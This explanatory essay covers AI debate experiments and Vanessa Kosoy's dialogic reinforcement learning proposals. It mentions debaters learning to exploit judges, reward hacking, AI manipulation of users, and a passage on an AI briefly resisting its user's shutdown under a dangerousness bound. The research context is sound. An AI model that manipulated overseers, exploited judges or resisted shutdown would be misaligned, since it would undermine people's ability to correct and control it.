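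Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers argued opposite sides. Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

The judges' confidence ratings were less impressive, with an average Brier penalty of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from one adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the ratings were only slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancy. A market maker has to predict probabilities like these, not just which answer the person will choose.

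In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain on less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a single adviser, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

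However, going by the percentages, only about 92 people seem to have judged the debates. If so, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 10 points, and these judges may have been no more accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also asked other judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be luck (p = 1.0), so it is unclear whether the debates changed people's understanding of a subject or only their view of one statement.

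Combining several people's judgements by weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in more diverse panels.

Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with AI judges that imitated particular people, which reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. A developer who replaced the person in market making with a model would save a lot of human time, but would need to test that model first.

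A market maker that predicted these human judges perfectly would still be wrong as often as they were, about 30% of the time on the COVID-19 claims and 42% on the science statements. Three rounds of debate cover only a fraction of the relevant arguments, so longer debates might make the judges more accurate, or might just give more room to the side that produces more arguments.

The benefit of debate seems to depend partly on what the debaters know. In earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting judges answer on their own. More recently, using debate to train models on mathematics improved accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another team found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than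 an ordinary method based on AI feedback.

Judges can also struggle when the AI is much more capable than they are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved. In the vault, the tampering that people most need to hear about relies on facts that only the stronger system has.

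## Dialogic reinforcement learning, in which the AI asks for probabilities

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes by the alignment researcher, describes dialogic reinforcement learning, in which an AI asks its user for probabilities, learns her beliefs and values from the replies, and looks for the actions that are best according to those beliefs and values. The AI asks what she believes now, whereas in market making a model predicts what a person would believe after reading every relevant argument. The notes develop the idea in prose and mathematics and report no implementation or experiment.

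### Subjective regret

Everitt and colleagues compared an agent with one that knew all the facts from the start, whereas Kosoy compares the AI with the best policy according to the user's own beliefs. Subjective regret is how much expected value the AI's policy loses relative to that best policy. The aim is for this loss to approach zero as the AI plans further ahead, since it then has time to learn what the user believes.

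Suppose action A pays 10 if an event E happens and nothing otherwise, while action B pays 6 for certain. A user who gives E a 70% chance values A at 7, so she favours A. But the AI can see a warning light that she can't. She thinks the light comes on a quarter of the time, and that E has a 40% chance when it is on and 80% when it is off, which averages to 70%.

| Policy | Value by the user's beliefs | Subjective regret |
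|---|---|---|
| Always B | 6 | 1.5 |
| Always A | 7 | 0.5 |
| B if the light is on, A if it is off | 7.5 | 0 |

When the light is on, A is worth only 4 by her conditional credence, so the AI should choose B. She would choose B too if she could see the light, so the AI isn't overruling her.

A policy can have no subjective regret and still be a mistake. If there is no light and E's true probability is 0.5, A is worth 5 and B is worth 6. The user still prefers A because her credence is 0.7, so following her preference yields 1 less than choosing B. Dialogic reinforcement learning therefore doesn't correct belief errors unless the AI observes something that would change the user's mind.

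Kosoy's defence is that someone deciding whether to run an AI has to judge it by her own beliefs, because that is what acting rationally means. A user can also hold beliefs about calculations she can't do herself. Someone who knows that a chess move came from an exhaustive search of the game knows it is a good move, even if she can't see why. Kosoy would let the user's beliefs refer to any computation, so that the AI could run the search and act on the result. Otherwise, the user's limited ability to calculate would also limit the AI.

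### Questions that come with explanations

The AI uses a formal language to ask the user questions about a model of the world. The model covers how the environment works, what the user values, and the processes that could manipulate her or damage her answers. It also covers the question-and-answer system and how the user behaves when she uses it. The AI might ask for the probability of a formal statement or the expected value of a quantity.

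Few people could read such a question, so the AI adds an explanation in ordinary language and tries to convince the user that it is accurate. The user first accepts, rejects or grades the explanation. If she accepts it and has an answer, she then answers the question.

For example, an AI that orders stock might ask the warehouse manager how likely they are to run out of batteries this week if it orders 200. If "run out" in the formal question means that every warehouse in the country is empty, the explanation is misleading and she should reject it. If she instead answers 5%, that might be sensible for her own warehouse, but the AI would record it as her credence that every warehouse will be empty. Ordinary surveys have this source of error too, but here the AI writes both versions of the question and the manager can read only one.

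Kosoy hopes that the AI and the user will gradually build a shared vocabulary. Once they agree on what "run out" means, the AI can use it to explain "shortage", and then use "shortage" to explain more complicated terms. The AI could also define terms by examples, as long as it generalises from them in a restricted way. To save the user's time, it could predict some of her answers instead of asking.

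The user can also ask the AI questions. The AI translates her question into the formal language, argues for and against the translation, and answers if she accepts it. This creates another risk, because a detailed description of a possible future could contain material that manipulates her. Kosoy suggests keeping answers short or designing the AI to recognise and withhold such material.

### Protecting the answers

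A question can be manipulative. Asking the manager how likely it is that her deputy is stealing may plant a suspicion she didn't have. Kosoy would therefore have the AI choose its questions by quantilisation, picking at random among the more useful ones. This assumes that useful questions are much easier to find than harmful ones.

In a discussion of a later proposal, she gives a limit on the risk. If a fraction *ε* of ordinary choices would corrupt the user and the AI picks from the best fraction *φ*, the chance of corruption is at most

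*ε* / *φ*

If one question in a million is harmful and the AI picks from the best 1%, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 for each question. That could still add up to almost 10% over 1,000 questions. Kosoy expects the AI to get better at avoiding harmful questions as it learns how corruption works, so the risk per question should fall.

To guard against misleading explanations, the AI also writes an argument against each one, as in debate. This should help if users are good at judging such arguments, but the debate experiments provide only modest evidence that they are.

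The AI's other actions can be dangerous too, so at first it follows a baseline policy that the designers consider fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a person. It departs from the baseline only as it learns which departures are safe, partly by asking and partly by exploring.

Kosoy wants the method to work with users who give poor answers:

- **Missing answers.** The designers can assume that the questions the user can answer are enough. Alternatively, they can compare the AI with a policy based on every answer it could have obtained, rather than on everything the user believes.
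- **Changing answers.** The AI gives later answers priority over earlier ones. When it has to do something irreversible, it asks for a committed answer and explains the trade-offs. The user can still change her mind afterwards, and the AI then recovers as well as it can.
- **Contradictory answers.** The AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it.

Kosoy also describes a way to stop the AI if the design is wrong. The AI starts with a small credence that all its assumptions are false and that it should shut down immediately. The user can confirm this without any explanation from the AI. The AI shuts down at once if it assigns a high enough probability to her confirming it at some point when nobody has manipulated her. But this comes too late if she would realise the problem only after a catastrophe.

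### When the user's beliefs change

People sometimes change their minds for reasons other than new evidence, such as forgetting things, getting tired or listening to a persuasive friend, so there may be no single set of beliefs for the AI to follow. Kosoy therefore treats each possible history as a separate player in a game. Each player judges the AI's policy by the user's beliefs and values at that point.

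The game is in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own action. Regret is then the sum of the shortfalls at the moments that actually occur, each measured by the user's beliefs at the time. If the user updates on the AI's observations exactly as probability theory requires, this sum equals ordinary subjective regret.

The user's beliefs include beliefs about how her own beliefs will change, and these tell the AI when to wait. Take the user with credence 0.7 in E again, and suppose she expects to know by tomorrow whether E will happen. She would then choose A if it will and B if it won't, so waiting is worth

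0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Acting today is worth 7, so the AI should wait if the delay lowers the value by less than 1.8. But if she expects a salesman to talk her into B tomorrow whatever the facts are, waiting is worth only 6 by her present beliefs, and the AI should take A today. Kosoy notes that this removes the need for a separate rule about committed answers.

The same framework separates two ways a person's values can seem to change. A woman who isn't sure whether she would like living by the sea might rent a house there for a month and find that she hates it. She has learned about the values she already had, which Kosoy calls a legitimate change. A drug that made her enjoy living anywhere would change the values themselves, which is illegitimate. The equilibrium policy has an incentive to encourage the first kind of change and avoid the second.

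But the AI relies on the user's beliefs to tell them apart. If she wrongly believes that the drug reveals what she has always wanted, the AI may classify it as a way of learning about her values and offer it to her.

Kosoy sees another advantage of dialogic reinforcement learning over systems that predict what someone will write after thinking for a long time. Such a system may consider futures in which a hostile AI has taken over and is writing the answers, which would let that AI influence the present. A user who knows about this danger won't trust answers from those futures, so an AI that follows her present beliefs won't either.

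### The dangerousness bound

All of this assumes that the AI can represent the user's beliefs accurately. Kosoy points out that if those beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model, the regret bound guarantees nothing. The AI might then be able to cause a catastrophe without being able to tell that the user would object.

She therefore adds a second requirement, which says roughly that running the AI shouldn't make things worse than not running it. Choose an event *S* that the AI can observe, such as the end of the month. In one case, the baseline policy runs until *S*, and in the other, the AI does. After *S*, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's beliefs. The AI's dangerousness is

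expected value with the baseline first − expected value with the AI first

If this is zero or negative for every choice of *S*, the AI is at least as good as the baseline. The definition includes what happens after *S* because an AI could otherwise do well now by destroying later opportunities. Suppose the baseline earns 20 this month and leaves the business able to earn 100 afterwards. The AI earns 30 this month by signing a bad ten-year contract, which reduces later earnings to 60. The AI is ahead by 10 at the end of the month, but its dangerousness is (20 + 100) − (30 + 60) = 30.

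Kosoy applies the bound to an AI whose user wants to shut it down, where the baseline is to comply. If the AI stops her by doing something irreversible to her, the loss is permanent and the AI's dangerousness is high. If it harmlessly blocks the shutdown for a long time, she loses value throughout the delay. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist only briefly, provided that the user's stated beliefs support the shutdown.

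Developers might also be able to use the bound with systems they don't fully understand. Kosoy suggests that such a system could provide a formal certificate of safety with each action it proposes. The developers would then need to trust only the program that checks the certificates.

One reader thought the bound was similar to attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Kosoy replied that her bound is a requirement that any algorithm might meet or fail, whereas attainable utility preservation is a particular change to a learning algorithm.

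### Checking a belief model with random questions

To achieve the dangerousness bound, the AI needs some reliable information about the user even when it can't model her fully. Kosoy suggests testing the AI's predictions of her answers on questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This test is valid without prior assumptions about her beliefs. The AI would then take only actions it can establish are safe from this information, and would otherwise stay with the baseline.

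Suppose the AI predicts the answers to 300 random questions and gets them all right. With probabilities, "right" might mean within five percentage points. If its real error rate were *e*, its chance of a perfect score would be

(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be about 4.9%. A perfect score therefore shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions. If each took half a minute, roughly as long as Collins and colleagues' annotators needed for an image, the user would spend 25 hours answering them.

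The result holds only for questions from the same distribution. If one question in 10,000 is about switching off a safety system, there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 test questions will be, so the AI could be wrong about every such question and still get a perfect score. An AI that searches for actions the user would approve of may also tend to choose those for which its predictions are too favourable, which makes its errors more common in its plans than in the test.

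A perfect score also shows only that the AI can predict what the user says, not that she is right.

The test assumes that the user's answers change only slowly. Kosoy acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since asking two ordinary questions in a different order may change the answers. She argues that when someone's beliefs are incoherent in this way, several interpretations are equally plausible and the AI can learn any of them. That seems reasonable if the interpretations lead to similar actions, but if one favours surgery and another doesn't, the order of the questions could decide the treatment.

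### Debate and other difficulties

Kosoy identifies a conflict between the dangerousness bound and the use of debate. The AI may become certain of how the user will answer a question, but in the worst case it can't be certain that no rebuttal would change her answer, however many it has tested. If debate is necessary to the method, Kosoy says, the bound seems impossible to achieve. Without debate, the user loses her main protection against misleading explanations.

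Another difficulty is that the user needs beliefs about what would happen if the AI acted differently. Kosoy proposes that the user treat the choice of the AI's program as the user's own action, and form beliefs about what would follow from each program. To turn these beliefs into a model the AI can use, Kosoy imagines an adversary who guesses the AI's policy and makes the world respond as the user would expect for that policy. If the AI then departs from the guess, it enters an imaginary state called Nirvana, where it gets the maximum reward forever. The AI plans for the worst case, and a wrong guess that leads to Nirvana is never the worst case, so only the correct guess affects its decisions. A reader found this device distasteful. Kosoy wasn't sure she liked it either, and said she would be interested in a solution without it.

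A reader also objected that the design had too many parts and asked whether they could all follow from one formal question. Kosoy doubted it, though she traced most of the parts to assumptions about the user. For instance, the design needs quantilisation and debate because some inputs can manipulate people, and it must handle incoherent answers because people have limited access to their own beliefs.

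### What Kosoy kept and replaced

In a later note, Kosoy proposes the Hippocratic principle, that an AI shouldn't make things worse, judged by the user's beliefs, than if the user handled them herself. This is similar to the dangerousness bound, with the user's behaviour as the baseline.

She illustrates it with a method that still uses stated probabilities but requires much less. A user working on a difficult task regularly reports how likely they are to have succeeded or failed by various dates if they continue alone. The AI learns how the user works and considers what they might do in the short term. It then chooses at random among the options that should lead the user to report the best chance of eventual success.

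The AI could raise that report by deceiving the user, so Kosoy counts corruption as a failure of the task. Her estimate of the chance that she will soon fail then sets an upper limit on the chance of corruption. If she gives a 0.1% chance of failing this week and the AI picks from the best tenth of her likely actions, the chance of corruption is at most 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. The AI should go ahead only if the expected improvement outweighs that risk. The limit relies on her estimate being accurate, and a user who doesn't notice a danger will report too low a number.

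The short periods matter because the user may expect to fail in the end. If she has little chance of success, someone may have deceived her in most of the futures where she reports success. She is much less likely to fail within a week, so an improved report at the end of the week is better evidence of real progress. Kosoy later added that this version wasn't completely right and linked to a better one.

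A reader questioned whether an AI could achieve much by taking only steps that people recognise as good, since chess programs often win with moves that people misjudge. Kosoy replied that an AI limited in this way could still play much better than its user. She accepted that it might lose to an unrestricted AI, but thought it might be good enough.

In another note, which she calls half-baked, Kosoy considers what the AI should believe before it has learned anything about the user. Ideally it would start from the user's own prior, meaning her beliefs before the evidence, but it has to learn what that is, and learning requires a prior. She suggests a prior that reproduces itself when the AI averages over what the user might believe. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and the user would give the first a credence of 0.8 if she lived in it and 0.4 if she lived in the second. Before any evidence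 arrives, the AI's prior for the first world should then be 2/3, because

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3

Kosoy thinks this may be too good to be true. The AI's prior would also change as evidence came in, which doesn't happen in standard Bayesian reasoning.

In her later proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI doesn't ask questions. Under each hypothesis about the universe, it looks for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It works out which of them are human, infers their goals from the programs that describe them, and acts on a combination of those goals. In theory, the AI gains nothing by later manipulating these people, because only their goals before the manipulation count.

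PreDCA has to infer people's goals without asking them, which is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Kosoy hopes to solve it by measuring how hard a goal is to achieve. In her account, behaviour counts as intelligent pursuit of a goal only if anything that achieved the goal equally well would be much more complicated than the goal itself. This excludes the explanation that people simply want to do whatever they do, because that goal is as complicated as their behaviour. But Kosoy has said that her formal conjecture on this point is probably false as stated, though another version might work.

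She also lists weaknesses in PreDCA itself. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps, and she has no concrete plan for building the part that recognises humans. Once the AI is confident about what people want, it will defer to its users only as far as those inferred goals require.
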